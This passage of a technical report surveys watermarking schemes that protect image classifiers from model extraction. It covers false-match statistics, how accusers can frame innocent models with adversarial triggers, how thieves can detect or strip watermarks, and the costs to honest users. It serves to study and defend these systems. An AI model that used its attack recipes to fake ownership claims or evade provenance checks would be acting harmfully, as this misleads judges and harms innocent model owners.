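In the hard-label tests, which depart further from the simulation, T2S's success rate was 98% on CIFAR-10, 69% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on Tiny-ImageNet. The stronger version of SSW scored 72%, 35% and 88%, so T2S had a clear advantage only on the first two datasets.

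Mei and colleagues also distilled the marked models into a smaller network, MobileNet-v2, using both the training images' true labels and the victim's answers. T2S's success rate fell to 74% ± 19 on CIFAR-10 and 81% ± 4 on CIFAR-100, compared with SSW's best results of 60% and 57%. On CIFAR-10, results varied too much between runs to show which scheme was better.

### How the designs and their tests differ

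The next table compares the five schemes. In its last column, "separately" means the test changed either the architecture or the query data but not both.

| Scheme | Where the triggers come from | What training adds | Did the surrogate differ from the victim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-based | random task images with random wrong labels | loss on the worst small change to each trigger | architecture and data, separately |
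| MAT | task images that resemble two classes | pull towards the new class's average features | held-out queries in the main test; architecture and other datasets, separately |
| MEA-Defender | combined images from two classes | limits on the triggers' output features; correct answers for other combinations | architecture; queries came from the same task |
| DeepTracer | combined images from four classes, filtered after training | pull towards the assigned class and push away from others | architecture and data, separately and together |
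| T2S | any fixed set; by default, class images with an added pattern | loss of a practice surrogate on the triggers | architecture and data, separately |

The success rates from these studies can't be used to rank the schemes, because the attackers had different data, networks and numbers of queries. Even for the margin-based scheme, the rate ranged from 22% to 82% on CIFAR-10 with soft labels. Comparisons within one study are more reliable, and they show what happens when the attacker's set-up differs from the victim's.

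The watermark was usually weaker when the surrogate's architecture differed from the victim's. In 2024, MAT's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 74% to 62% with a VGG11 surrogate. DeepTracer's fell from 83% with the victim's own architecture to 71% with AlexNet and 42% with DenseNet161, a much deeper network, although all these surrogates were about equally accurate. T2S's rate did not fall with another convolutional network, but it dropped from nearly 100% to between 81% and 85% with two transformer-based networks. An attacker can choose any architecture, so a test that reuses the victim's probably overstates the watermark's strength in practice.

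Querying with images from a different dataset had mixed effects. House-number queries lowered the success rate from 82% to 72% for the margin-based scheme and from 74% to 67% for MAT. Queries from CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, however, raised DeepTracer's success rate from 83% to more than 99%, and T2S's mark survived at least as well with most outside datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that varied images expose more of the features in their combined triggers. Mei and colleagues suggest that training on the task partly suppresses the watermark in the victim's answers to task images, but not to unfamiliar ones. Neither group tested its explanation directly.

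## When does a match prove that a model was stolen?

A suspected model that repeats the owner's chosen answers may have copied them, but it may also match by coincidence or because someone picked trigger inputs that most models get wrong in the same way. Statistics can rule out coincidence if the owner knows how often independently trained models match. Guarding against dishonestly chosen triggers requires dated records and an independent judge.

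### The chance of an accidental match

In DAWN, Szyller and colleagues let a suspected model miss a share e of the triggers and still count as a copy. If an innocent model matches each of n triggers with probability q, its chance of passing is

P = Σ C(n, i) · (1 − q)ⁱ · qⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from 0 to e · n, rounded down

Here i is the number of misses, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n triggers. The paper sets q to 1/m, where m is the number of classes, which treats the answers of a model that was not stolen as random guesses.

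For a ten-class model, q is 0.1. If e is 0.5, a model counts as stolen when it matches at least half of the triggers. With four triggers, an innocent model matches at least two, and is wrongly judged stolen, about 5% of the time. With 20 triggers, the chance is about seven in a million. DAWN uses 109 triggers for ten-class models, so at least 55 must match, and the chance falls to about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The paper gives the formula and the number of triggers, but these probabilities were calculated for this report.

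In Szyller and colleagues' example, a service has a million clients, each with a separate trigger set. A judge who tests a model against every set has a million chances to find a false match, even if the model wasn't stolen. To keep the total chance of a false match below 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰, the chance for each set must be below 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶. A set of 109 triggers meets that limit.

Models with more classes need fewer triggers, because a random answer is less likely to match. The paper uses 47 triggers for 43 classes and 27 for 256 classes. The owner calculates the watermark ratio by dividing the number of triggers by the number of queries a useful attack needs. For a ten-class model that takes 100,000 queries to copy, 109 triggers give a ratio of 0.11%. For a digit classifier that takes 25,600, the ratio is 0.43%.

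### If innocent models match more often

Real classifiers don't answer at random. An accurate innocent model usually gives the correct answer, which never matches a false label. But DAWN picks its false labels from the victim model's most probable classes, which other models may also confuse. The next table applies the formula to higher values of q. Its figures are also new calculations, not results from the paper.

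| Share of triggers that an innocent model matches | Chance of matching at least 55 of 109 | Chance of matching at least 14 of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 20% | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30% | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻² |

If innocent models match 30% of triggers, a judge who tried a million sets of 109 triggers should expect about six false matches. The sets of 27 triggers for 256-class models are much more sensitive to this rate. They meet the target only if innocent models match about one trigger in 256, and at 30% the judge should expect around 14,000 false matches in a million sets.

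The owner could compensate by using more triggers or raising the pass mark. If innocent models match 30% of the triggers, a ten-class service would need about 630 triggers to get back below 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶. The owner could instead keep 109 triggers and require 87 matches, but that test would miss a surrogate like the weakest one in DAWN's main results, which repeated 71% of the false labels.

Measured false-match rates are much lower than 30%. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; USENIX Security 2024) reports tests of independently trained models on honestly made DAWN triggers. The highest rates were 1% on CIFAR-10, 3% on ten classes of ImageNet and 7% on a set of face photographs. This suggests that 1/m is a cautious assumption for ordinary images of a ten-class task. It may not be cautious when an attacker queries with unrelated photographs, as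 in Knockoff Nets, because an innocent model then has no correct class to choose.

The formula also treats matches as independent events. If many triggers are similar photographs with the same false label, an innocent model that gives one of them that label may give it to all of them, which makes a high number of accidental matches more likely. An owner can check for both problems by running the trigger sets on several independently trained models before accusing anyone.

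### How few queries EWE needs

An entangled watermark uses one trigger set for all clients, so its owner doesn't need to correct for a million tests. Jia and colleagues used a t-test to check whether the suspected model's watermark success rate differed from 1/m by more than random variation would explain. They considered 1/m a conservative estimate of the false-match rate.

The owner needs about 30 queries for 95% confidence if the success rate is above 23%. The analysis didn't go below 30 because the test relies on the average being roughly normally distributed. At 18.74%, EWE's lowest rate after extraction, the owner needs just under 100 queries, and the number climbs steeply as the rate approaches the reference value. The 18.74% already has the false-match rate subtracted, so the surrogate may have been somewhat easier to identify.

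A confidence of 95% is weak support for an accusation of theft. An owner who tested 20 unrelated models would expect to wrongly flag one of them by chance. *DAWN*'s standard of 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴ is far stricter. *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (2026), which marks video generators, also sets a stricter standard, limiting the chance of a false positive to one in a million. An EWE owner with a 23% success rate and a 10% false-match rate would need roughly 400 queries to meet the one-in-a-million limit and still catch 99% of real copies.

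The reference value isn't always conservative either. Jia and colleagues' figures imply that about 19 matches in 100 queries are enough for a positive result. An innocent model with the 17.5% false-match rate that Xiao and colleagues found in 2025 would reach 19 matches about 40% of the time.

### Choosing the pass mark

An alternative is to measure the watermark success rate on real models and set the threshold between the rates for copies and those for innocent models. Yang and colleagues tested many marked and clean models and chose a threshold of 20% for DeepTracer. Lv and colleagues used 30% for MEA-Defender.

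Liu and colleagues compared three ways to set the match rate above which a model is judged stolen. A judge could use the highest rate among independent models, which catches most copies but may also catch an innocent model that scores slightly higher. Using the lowest rate among known copies protects innocent suspects better, but a thief then only has to weaken the watermark a little to escape detection. Liu and colleagues considered the average of the rates for copies and independent models the most sensible in practice.

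The judge should set the match threshold before seeing any claim and apply it to everyone. To do this, the judge must train models and make trigger sets in advance, and the threshold will still depend on which copies the judge tests.

### DAWN's judge and public register

A low probability of a chance match is only meaningful if the owner chose the triggers without looking at the suspected model. Otherwise, a dishonest claimant could search for inputs on which the suspected model disagrees with another model and present the suspected model's answers as a watermark, so that every trigger would match.

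DAWN therefore requires a time-stamped public register, for example on a blockchain. The owner publishes a hash of the victim model, and then a hash of each client's trigger set and false labels, linked to the model's hash. These hashes commit the owner to the model, trigger sets and labels without revealing them. As a client sends more queries, the owner can register larger versions of that client's trigger set.

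To make a claim, the owner privately gives a trusted judge the victim model and the trigger set of the client under suspicion, and tells the judge where to find the suspected model's API. The judge then takes five steps:

1. Hash the trigger set and find the matching entry in the register.
2. Hash the victim model and check that the entry refers to it.
3. Check that the owner registered the model before the trigger set.
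4. Query the suspected model and check that it misses few enough of the triggers.
5. Query the victim model and check that its own answers differ from the false labels.

The judge also counts how many trigger sets the owner has registered, because every extra set raises the chance of an accidental match. The judge rejects the claim if any step fails. Szyller and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could act as the judge, so that neither side has to trust a person with its model.

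A suspect can contest the verdict by privately giving the judge the model behind the API. The judge checks that the model gives the same answers as the API on the triggers and looks up its registration date. If the suspect registered it before the owner registered the victim model, the judge treats it as an original. A suspect that never registered its model cannot use this defence.

The published rules compare the dates of the two models but don't require the trigger set to be older than the suspected model. An owner with an early registration could therefore wait for a competitor's model, find inputs that produce a match and register them as some client's triggers. Liu and colleagues' general version of the procedure avoids this by putting the model and the triggers into one dated record, which must be older than the suspect's.

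*MeMark* (2026), which describes a watermark for spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in short pulses, shows how easily someone can fit evidence to a finished model. A claimant who could inspect the model chose input pairs to fit its existing outputs, and so matched all 32 bits of an output watermark that nobody had planted. Before this selection, the claimant matched 16 bits, as expected from guessing. *MeMark* therefore requires the owner to register the key before publishing the model, but notes that a claimant who registers many keys still has a better chance of an accidental match.

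### Triggers made to frame innocent models

Dated records don't stop an accuser who can predict the mistakes of models that don't exist yet. Liu and colleagues showed how to do this with adversarial examples, normal-looking images with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Such images often fool other models trained on similar data, even ones with different architectures.

The accuser first trains several models on data like the future victim's. The accuser then takes an ordinary image, chooses a wrong label y for it, and repeatedly changes the pixels to reduce

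L(F₀(x), y) + Σ βₖ L(Fₖ(x), y)

F₀ is the accuser's main model, the Fₖ are the other models, L is the loss for the wrong label, and βₖ is the weight of each extra model. In the experiments, the accuser took 100 steps and changed each pixel value by at most 16, so people could still easily recognise the original picture. Using several models steers the search towards changes that fool models in general. The accuser then registers the images as a trigger set.

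For CIFAR-10, the accuser trained ten extra models, at 18 minutes each on one graphics processor, and then needed about 14 minutes to make 100 triggers. Even with a main model that was only 75% accurate, the accuser could frame a model that was 86% accurate under every scheme tested, if the judge used the average pass mark.

Framing a model under DAWN takes an extra step, because the owner's secret key determines the false label for each image. The accuser first computes that label, then alters the image until models output it. The alteration must not change the label the key assigns. It usually doesn't, because DAWN's mapping function is meant to give near-identical images the same code. In the tests, the altered image kept the original's code in more than 88% of cases, and the accuser can discard the rest. The accuser then claims that a client sent the altered images. To pass the check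 on the victim model's own answers, the accuser can retrain that model to classify the altered images correctly.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes and attacked six: DAWN, EWE, the wrong-label watermark of Adi and colleagues, a watermark with hidden triggers, and two methods that recognise a model without planting anything in it. The next table covers DAWN and EWE in the hardest setting, where the accuser's model and the innocent model had different architectures and training data. The strict pass mark is the lowest match rate among known copies.

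| Innocent model's task | Scheme | Highest match on honest triggers | Average pass mark | Strict pass mark | Match on prepared triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | EWE | 2% | 33% | 64% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10 | DAWN | 1% | 39% | 76% | 69% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | EWE | 12% | 38% | 63% | 88% |
| ImageNet, ten classes | DAWN | 3% | 43% | 82% | 88% |
| Faces (Amazon Rekognition) | EWE | 4% | 3% | 2% | 68% |
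| Faces (Amazon Rekognition) | DAWN | 7% | 26% | 45% | 68% |

DAWN and EWE have the same match rates in the last column because the attack makes the same kind of image for both. Rekognition is a commercial service, and the researchers knew neither its architecture nor its training data. For that row, they trained the honest comparison models themselves.

The false claims passed the average mark for all six schemes. According to the paper's text, they also passed the strict mark for every scheme except the one with hidden triggers, but they failed it for DAWN on CIFAR-10 too, with 69% against a required 76%. The strict marks are unusually hard to pass because the copies used to set them were fine-tuned from the accuser's own model and stay closer to it than an ordinary surrogate would. The EWE marks for faces are very low because known copies matched fewer honest triggers than innocent models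 did, so no pass mark could have separated the two.

DAWN's binomial formula gives false reassurance for prepared triggers. If an innocent model had a probability q of 0.1 of matching each trigger, it would match 69 of 100 with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵. For prepared triggers, q is closer to 0.7, so an innocent model would be expected to match about 70 of 100.

*FIT-Print* (2025) later found the same weakness in three fingerprinting methods, which identify a model by its existing behaviour instead of a watermark. After the paper's attack, innocent models appeared about as similar to the accuser's model as real copies did, or more so. *SWAP* (2025) also lists false claims among the threats to soft prompts, which are learned inputs that adapt a large model to a task.

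The attack requires data that resemble the innocent model's training data. Such data are easy to get if the model was trained on public image sets or faces, but may be hard to get if it was trained on rare or private records. Liu and colleagues did not test the latter case.

### Catching a false claim

A judge can train several independent models and reject any trigger set that makes them all look stolen. This test works because triggers prepared by a dishonest accuser fool most models, while those made honestly should fool only copies. Liu and colleagues consider it more effective than asking for a cryptographic proof that the accuser followed the procedure, because such a proof can't show that the accuser didn't rig the starting images.

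An accuser who submits many claims could learn how the judge's models behave and prepare triggers that don't fool them. The judge would need to limit claims or charge for them. The check also depends on time-stamped records. If the judge doesn't require them, the accuser can query an existing model and make triggers that fool only that one, so testing the triggers on the judge's own models would not expose the false claim. Liu and colleagues knew of no model in use that had such a time stamp.

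The judge could also choose the triggers. This works for watermarks whose triggers don't depend on the model, and it could work for EWE, whose triggers do, if the owner submits the model first. It doesn't work for DAWN, because clients supply the inputs. The judge would also have to be involved for every protected model, including the many that are never disputed.

For DAWN, clients could instead sign their queries so the owner can't alter them later. To save effort, each client could periodically sign one summary of all its recent queries. An accuser might still persuade a client to send prepared images. Liu and colleagues suggest punishing clients who sign such images, though they admit this may not be realistic.

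An innocent company can also use adversarial training to defend against false accusations. On CIFAR-10, this cut the match rate on one type of prepared trigger from 94% to 33%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. Adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. The 33% match rate was still above the 29% average threshold for claiming theft under the scheme of Adi and colleagues. An accuser can also respond by making larger changes to the trigger images.

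### When the suspect recognises the test

All of these procedures assume that the suspect's API answers test queries as it would any others. A thief who recognises the test queries can refuse to answer them or return a different answer. The owner has to keep EWE's trigger pattern secret because a thief who knows it can easily block queries that contain it.

A thief who doesn't know the pattern can look for unusual inputs. In 2020, Jia and colleagues tested two standard anomaly detectors on a surrogate for Fashion MNIST. Both used the activations of the surrogate's last hidden layer. The surrogate would give a random answer to any input the detector flagged.

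| Detector | What it looks for | Triggers caught | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Outlier Factor | inputs in sparser regions than their neighbours | 99.9% | 7.0 points |
| Isolation Forest | inputs that a few random splits separate from the rest | 92.8% | 8.6 points |

Accuracy drops because the detectors also flag ordinary images. Jia and colleagues count this as a defeat for the thief, but some thieves might accept a loss of seven points to avoid being identified. A random answer matches a trigger's label one time in ten, the same rate expected of an innocent model in the t-test, so the first detector would leave the owner with almost no evidence. EWE aims to make triggers look like ordinary inputs inside the network, but a standard detector could still distinguish most of them, at least in the surrogate's last hidden layer.

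DAWN's triggers are harder to spot because they are ordinary queries with no added pattern. But the thief sent every one of them to the victim's API and may have kept a list of its queries. The thief's API can check for an exact copy in a list of 100,000 images in about 44 milliseconds and return a different answer if it finds one.

The judge can get around the list by adding a little noise to each trigger. In DAWN's tests, the surrogates matched between 51% and 100% of the triggers at a noise level of 0.25, so even the lowest would just count as stolen if the test lets a model miss half. At 0.4, three of the six surrogates matched less than a third. The judge therefore has to choose the noise level carefully, because the margin is very small for some surrogates.

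To recognise a noisy trigger, the thief has to find the most similar image in the list instead of an identical one. Szyller and colleagues found that searching 100,000 ImageNet images took more than seven seconds per query, too slow for a commercial API. But they compared each query with every stored image and did not test approximate methods, which are much faster because they check only a small part of a collection. The thief would also have to decide how similar an image must be to count as a match, and would give wrong answers to honest customers whose photographs resemble those on the list.

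## What do the schemes cost honest users and the owner?

A watermark can make a service less accurate. DAWN deliberately returns some wrong answers, while watermark training, as in EWE, can make the model itself worse. Such training also takes extra computing time and can make the model easier to fool with small changes to an input.

### How much accuracy DAWN gives up

DAWN alters a share r of all answers, the watermark ratio. Altering an answer only costs accuracy if the model would have been right, so for a model with accuracy A,

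accuracy lost = r · A

The formula slightly overstates the loss. When the model is wrong, DAWN's shuffle sometimes happens to put the correct class on top.

As the previous section explained, the owner chooses r so that the N queries an attacker needs for a useful copy produce the n triggers needed for proof:

r = n / N

Szyller and colleagues print this fraction inverted, which would give a ratio of 235 for their digit classifier, but their results use the correct fraction.

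For the MNIST digit classifier, 109 of 25,600 queries are triggers (0.43%), which lowers accuracy by 0.42 percentage points, from 99.1% to 98.7%. For the Caltech-256 object classifier, 27 of 100,000 queries are triggers (0.027%), which lowers its 74.4% accuracy by 0.02 points, too little to change the rounded figure. The other four models in the 2019 study lose between 0.05 and 0.17 points.

Even a small loss of accuracy can raise an accurate model's error rate by a large proportion. The digit classifier's error rate rises from 0.9% to about 1.3%, an increase of almost half. The object classifier already gets a quarter of its images wrong, so no customer would notice the difference.

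If attackers learn to copy a model with fewer queries, the owner still needs the same number of triggers and so has to alter a larger share of the answers.

| Queries needed for a copy | Ratio for 109 triggers (10 classes) | Ratio for 27 triggers (256 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| 25,000 | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| 5,000 | 2.2% | 0.54% |
| 1,000 | 10.9% | 2.7% |

Xiao and colleagues used 25,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNette, both ten-class tasks. DAWN would need ratios of about 0.44% and 2.2% against these attacks. An owner who had set the ratio for 100,000 queries would give the ImageNette attacker only about five triggers.

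DAWN picks inputs by their hash values, so these ratios produce the intended number of triggers only on average, and about half of all attackers would receive fewer. To give 99% of attackers at least 109 triggers, the owner would have to aim for about 135, which raises the digit classifier's ratio to 0.53%. For a minimum of 27 triggers, the target would be about 41.

The ratio also rises in proportion to the number of accounts that share an attack. Szyller and colleagues calculate that the Caltech-256 service could identify 35 colluding accounts and still lose less than 1% of its accuracy. The digit classifier would exceed that limit with three accounts.

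### Who receives the wrong answers

Honest customers receive DAWN's wrong answers at the same rate as thieves. If DAWN alters 0.43% of answers, a service that handles a million queries a day sends out about 4,300 wrong ones. An honest customer who submits 1,000 images has a 99% chance of getting at least one. At the Caltech-256 ratio, the chance is 24%.

DAWN's false answers fall on clear and blurred photographs alike, whereas a classifier's ordinary mistakes tend to fall on difficult inputs, such as the blurred ones. The false answers also have confidence scores like those of real answers, so a customer who sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer will miss many of them.

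This matters most when one wrong answer can do serious harm. Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 scans to a service that reports whether each shows a disease, and 1,000 of the patients are ill. If the model is otherwise accurate, then at a ratio of 0.43% the service would report about four ill patients as healthy and about 420 healthy patients as ill, although its average accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point.

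A yes-or-no test would probably need a higher ratio than that. DAWN's formula assumes that an innocent model has a 50% chance of matching each trigger when there are only two classes. With a pass mark of 80%, the owner would need about 290 triggers instead of 109. The owner could exempt hospitals and other trusted customers, but a copy made through their accounts would carry no watermark.

Schemes that shift probabilities without changing the top class avoid false labels, but they still affect customers who use the probabilities. Suppose a customer sends every answer with confidence below 0.90 to a human reviewer. With the settings Chakraborty and colleagues used for DynaMarks in 2022, an answer with an original confidence of 0.95 would fall below the threshold about three-quarters of the time. The customer would get the right class but pay for many unnecessary reviews.

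### What entanglement costs

In 2020, Jia and colleagues compared the accuracy of EWE models with that of models carrying an ordinary watermark.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary watermark | EWE | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | 99.03% | 98.91% | 0.12 |
| Fashion MNIST, small convolutional | 90.48% | 90.31% | 0.17 |
| Speech Commands, recurrent | 98.11% | 97.50% | 0.61 |
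| Fashion MNIST, ResNet-18 | 91.64% | 88.33% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.82% | 85.41% | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.11% | 53.85% | 0.26 |

The average loss is 0.81 points, but most of it comes from the ResNet for Fashion MNIST. Without that model, the average is 0.31. The comparison also leaves out any accuracy already lost to the ordinary watermark, so it measures only the part of EWE's accuracy loss that entanglement adds.

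The owner can trade some of the watermark's strength for accuracy. Jia and colleagues trained models with many combinations of settings, including the source and target classes, the weight κ on the overlap loss, and the ratio of ordinary to watermark batches. On Fashion MNIST, each further gain in accuracy weakened the watermark more than the one before. On Speech Commands, many combinations left almost no watermark, but a few gave a strong one with little loss of accuracy.

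An owner therefore can't rely on the default settings. Jia and colleagues did not determine how the best settings depend on the dataset, so the owner has to search for them again for each new task.

### Accuracy in later comparisons

In *Reliable Model Watermarking*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained several watermarked models under the same conditions and compared them with their own scheme, UAE watermarking. The 2026 version of *Neural Honeytrace* provides a second comparison. The table gives the accuracy that honest customers would get, with a dash where the study reported no usable figure.

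| Study | Dataset and network | Unmarked | DAWN | EWE | Margin-based | MEA-Defender | Study's own scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | – | – | 93% | 86% | 85% | 94% |
| Zhu and colleagues | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | – | – | 73% | 69% | 59% | 80% |
| Zhu and colleagues | ImageNette, ResNet-18 | 98% | – | 96% | 90% | 88% | 98% |
| *Neural Honeytrace* | CIFAR-10, VGG16 | – | 91% | 90% | – | 90% | 91% |
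| *Neural Honeytrace* | CIFAR-100, VGG16 | – | 74% | 71% | – | 71% | 73% |
| *Neural Honeytrace* | CUB-200, ResNet-50 | – | – | 82% | – | 83% | 80% |

Only the ImageNette row includes an unmarked model for comparison. Relative to that model, EWE lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, the margin-based scheme by 8.5, MEA-Defender by 10.4 and UAE watermarking by 0.3. The other rows show how the schemes rank on accuracy, but not how much each one lowered it.

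On CIFAR-100, MEA-Defender was 14 points less accurate than EWE in the 2024 study but equally accurate in the later one. The studies used different networks and training settings, so an owner would have to measure the accuracy loss on their own model.

Neural Honeytrace did slightly worse than the other schemes on CUB-200. The model's owner can raise accuracy by lowering the similarity setting d or increasing the two exponents, but either change weakens the watermark.

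In the 2024 tests, the attacker's copy was sometimes more accurate than the model honest customers used. The margin-based CIFAR-10 model was 86% accurate and MEA-Defender's model was 85% accurate, but surrogates trained on their answers both reached 89%. The attacker queried each model with the images it was trained on. The surrogates probably recovered some accuracy because they never had to learn the triggers.

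### How an average can hide a ruined class

A trained-in watermark can concentrate its damage on a few classes. To show this, Zhu and colleagues built a deliberately crude watermark for CIFAR-100 by labelling ordinary images of one class as another and training the model on them often. The model then gave the false label to new images of that class as well. The surrogate learned the false label from those answers, so the watermark survived extraction better than any published scheme they compared it with.

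In the extreme case, the model misclassified the entire source class, yet its overall accuracy fell by only about one point because CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes. An owner should check the accuracy of each class, especially the watermark's source and target classes.

Zhu and colleagues argue that some published schemes survive extraction partly because the watermarked model misclassifies ordinary images. In their tests, the margin-based and MEA-Defender models misclassified 12% and 5% of their own CIFAR-10 training images, whereas an ordinary ResNet-18 learns nearly all of them. When the attacker left out the misclassified images, the watermark success rate in the surrogate fell from 79% to 53% for the margin-based scheme and from 88% to 30% for MEA-Defender. At least part of each watermark had therefore reached the surrogate through these errors, which honest customers would receive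 too.

### Easier to fool with small changes

Zhu and colleagues suspected that watermarked models would be especially vulnerable to adversarial examples, the slightly altered images that a dishonest accuser can also use to frame innocent models. Memorising triggers with false labels teaches a model shortcuts from certain features to wrong classes, and an attacker might be able to activate a shortcut without knowing the trigger.

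They tested ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNette with two attacks. The first, Pixel Backdoor, looks for a single pattern δ that causes errors when added to many different images:

maximise Σ ℓ(f(x + δ), y), where δ changes at most 200 pixels

Here f(x + δ) is the model's answer to the altered image, y is the correct class and ℓ is the loss. The second attack, a version of AutoAttack, finds a separate change of at most 50 pixels for each image. The limits are about 0.4% and 0.1% of an image's pixels. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

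| Model | One pattern for all images | Separate change for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 2% | 32% |
| EWE | 83% | 85% |
| Randomized smoothing | 71% | 72% |
| Margin-based | 12% | 39% |
| MEA-Defender | 67% | 80% |
| UAE watermarking | 3% | 21% |

A pattern that barely affected the unmarked model fooled the EWE-marked model more than four times out of five. Any wrong answer counted as a success, but the marked model assigned many of the altered images to the watermark's target class. When the attacker specifically tried to get source-class images classified as the target class, the attack succeeded 81% of the time against EWE and 8% against the unmarked model.

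Earlier researchers used similar searches to look for a watermark's trigger and judged the searches a failure because the recovered pattern didn't match the real one. That result is reassuring if the attacker wants to find and remove the watermark, but an attacker who only wants the model to give wrong answers can use any pattern that activates the shortcut.

The margin-based model held up better, probably because its training already includes small changes to the triggers. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained both this model and an unmarked one to resist altered versions of ordinary images, and the marked model was still easier to fool. In another test, they searched for a pattern that, when subtracted from the mislabelled triggers, made the model classify them correctly. Adding that pattern to new images caused many more errors than random noise did, which suggests that even random false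 labels teach the model a shortcut that an attacker could use.

Both attacks use a model's inner workings to search for changes. An API customer can't see those inner workings, but can extract a surrogate and run the search on it. Patterns found on a surrogate of the MEA-Defender model fooled the original 48% of the time, compared with 16% for patterns found on an unmarked model. The surrogate had inherited the shortcut along with the watermark, so a watermark that survives copying well can also help someone attack the original service.

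These results come from one small dataset and one type of network, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. They also don't apply directly to DAWN, which leaves the victim model unchanged. If memorising false labels causes the weakness, DAWN should create it in the thief's copy, not in the owner's service.

### Triggers with correct labels

Zhu and colleagues address the problem by giving the triggers correct labels. Their method, UAE watermarking (for "unrestricted adversarial examples"), trains the owner's model to correctly classify realistic images that ordinary classifiers get wrong.

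To make the images, the owner uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. The owner asks for a particular class, such as a church, and steers the process so that a classifier fails to recognise the result. The steering can change the initial noise, the intermediate steps or the finished picture. At an intermediate step, for example, it applies

x ← x + ξ · ∇ℓ(f(x), c)

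where x is the unfinished picture, c is its intended class and ξ sets the size of the change. The diffusion model keeps the picture looking like a church, while each change makes the classifier less likely to say so.

To help the attacker's surrogate model learn the mark, the owner also trains the victim model to give similar answers when a patch of an image is missing. The owner then spreads the victim's probabilities more evenly across the classes, which gives the surrogate more information to learn from.

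A strong model might classify many triggers correctly without having copied anything. The owner therefore keeps a second set of similar images that the marked model still gets wrong, and subtracts a suspect's accuracy on this set from its accuracy on the triggers. For unmarked models, the difference was between −1% and 0.2%. For surrogates, it was 88% on CIFAR-10, 83% on CIFAR-100 and 68% on ImageNette.

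UAE watermarking barely reduced accuracy on ImageNette, and it made the model harder to fool with changes made separately for each image. But the model's owner needs a diffusion model that can produce convincing images for the task, which may be hard to get for specialised data such as medical scans.

### Training, storage and checking

API-side schemes require no extra training, but DAWN has to store a trigger set for every client. Szyller and colleagues estimated that each set would take up between 0.1 and 3.9 megabytes, so a million sets would need a few terabytes at most.

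Checking a model takes little time if the owner already suspects a particular client. In the DAWN experiments, 27 queries to the Caltech-256 model took a quarter of a second on one graphics processor. Searching 100,000 clients' trigger sets would take seven hours. Testing five triggers from each set first would cut this to an hour and a quarter, and the judge could then run the full test on any set that matched.

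Trained-in schemes require more computation before the service opens. Jia and colleagues suggest a watermark set about half the size of the ordinary training data, and estimate that EWE trains on 1.5 to 2 times as much data as usual. If computing time rises in proportion, a ten-day training run would take 15 to 20 days. Searching for good settings requires more runs.

Several later schemes also require extra models, such as MAT's unmarked model and the practice surrogates of DeepTracer and T2S. In any scheme that trains the mark into the victim model, the owner has to retrain that model to change the mark.

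### Use in commercial services

The papers that introduced DAWN, EWE, Neural Honeytrace and UAE watermarking don't name any commercial API that uses these schemes. A company could keep its use of a trained-in watermark secret, and would have some reason to do so.

Using DAWN's public register would make it harder for the owner to hide the scheme, but in 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no model in use with a time-stamped record.

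## Can an attacker keep the watermark out while making the copy?

In most of the extraction tests described so far, the attacker trained on every answer the API returned. An attacker who suspects a watermark can try to discard false answers, which may stand out when the attacker asks about similar inputs, or use a training method that discourages the network from memorising single exceptions. DAWN is the most vulnerable because a surrogate has to learn its false labels one by one, but later attacks have also kept trained-in watermarks out of the copy.

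### Training that discourages memorising

Szyller and colleagues tested two kinds of regularisation in the DAWN paper (2019, revised in 2021). Weight decay pulls a network's weights towards zero throughout training, which makes it harder to build the large weights needed to fit an isolated exception. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, so the network can't rely on a few of them to store one image.

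In these tests, the attacker had the victim's whole training set, with correct labels except for 250 false ones. The table gives the surrogate's accuracy and then its watermark success rate, both at the stage of training with the highest reported accuracy.

| Surrogate | Ordinary training | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine layers | 79% / 92% | 77% / 25% (dropout) |
| Traffic signs, five layers | 89% / 95% | 79% / 25% (weight decay) |
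| Digits, five layers | 97% / 98% | 53% / 9% (dropout) |
| Caltech-256 | 73% / 93% (ResNet-34) | 59% / 36% (DenseNet-121, dropout) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 90% / 99% | 89% / 100% (weight decay) |

Szyller and colleagues state that, apart from the digit classifier, the affected surrogates were nearly as accurate as unmarked models while the watermark success rate fell to between 20% and 35%. Only the nine-layer CIFAR-10 network roughly fits that description. The traffic-sign network lost ten points of accuracy, and the Caltech-256 comparison involves two different architectures. The CIFAR-10 result is still serious because the attacker removed nearly three-quarters of the mark while losing two points of accuracy. Neither method worked on the large networks for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, probably because those networks have a lot of spare capacity.

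They handle the weak cases by accepting a lower match rate. With 250 triggers, a judge could let a suspected model miss 80% of them and still count it as a match. By DAWN's formula, an innocent ten-class model would then wrongly match about 1.7 times in a million, so a judge who tried a million clients' trigger sets should expect one or two false matches. With the 109 triggers DAWN normally uses for ten classes, the chance rises to about one in a thousand.

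The formula assumes that innocent models match 10% of triggers. The highest rate that Liu and colleagues later measured for honest DAWN triggers on CIFAR-10 was only 1%. At that rate, the chance with 109 triggers drops to about 3 × 10⁻²². A lower pass mark could therefore work if innocent models match that rarely.

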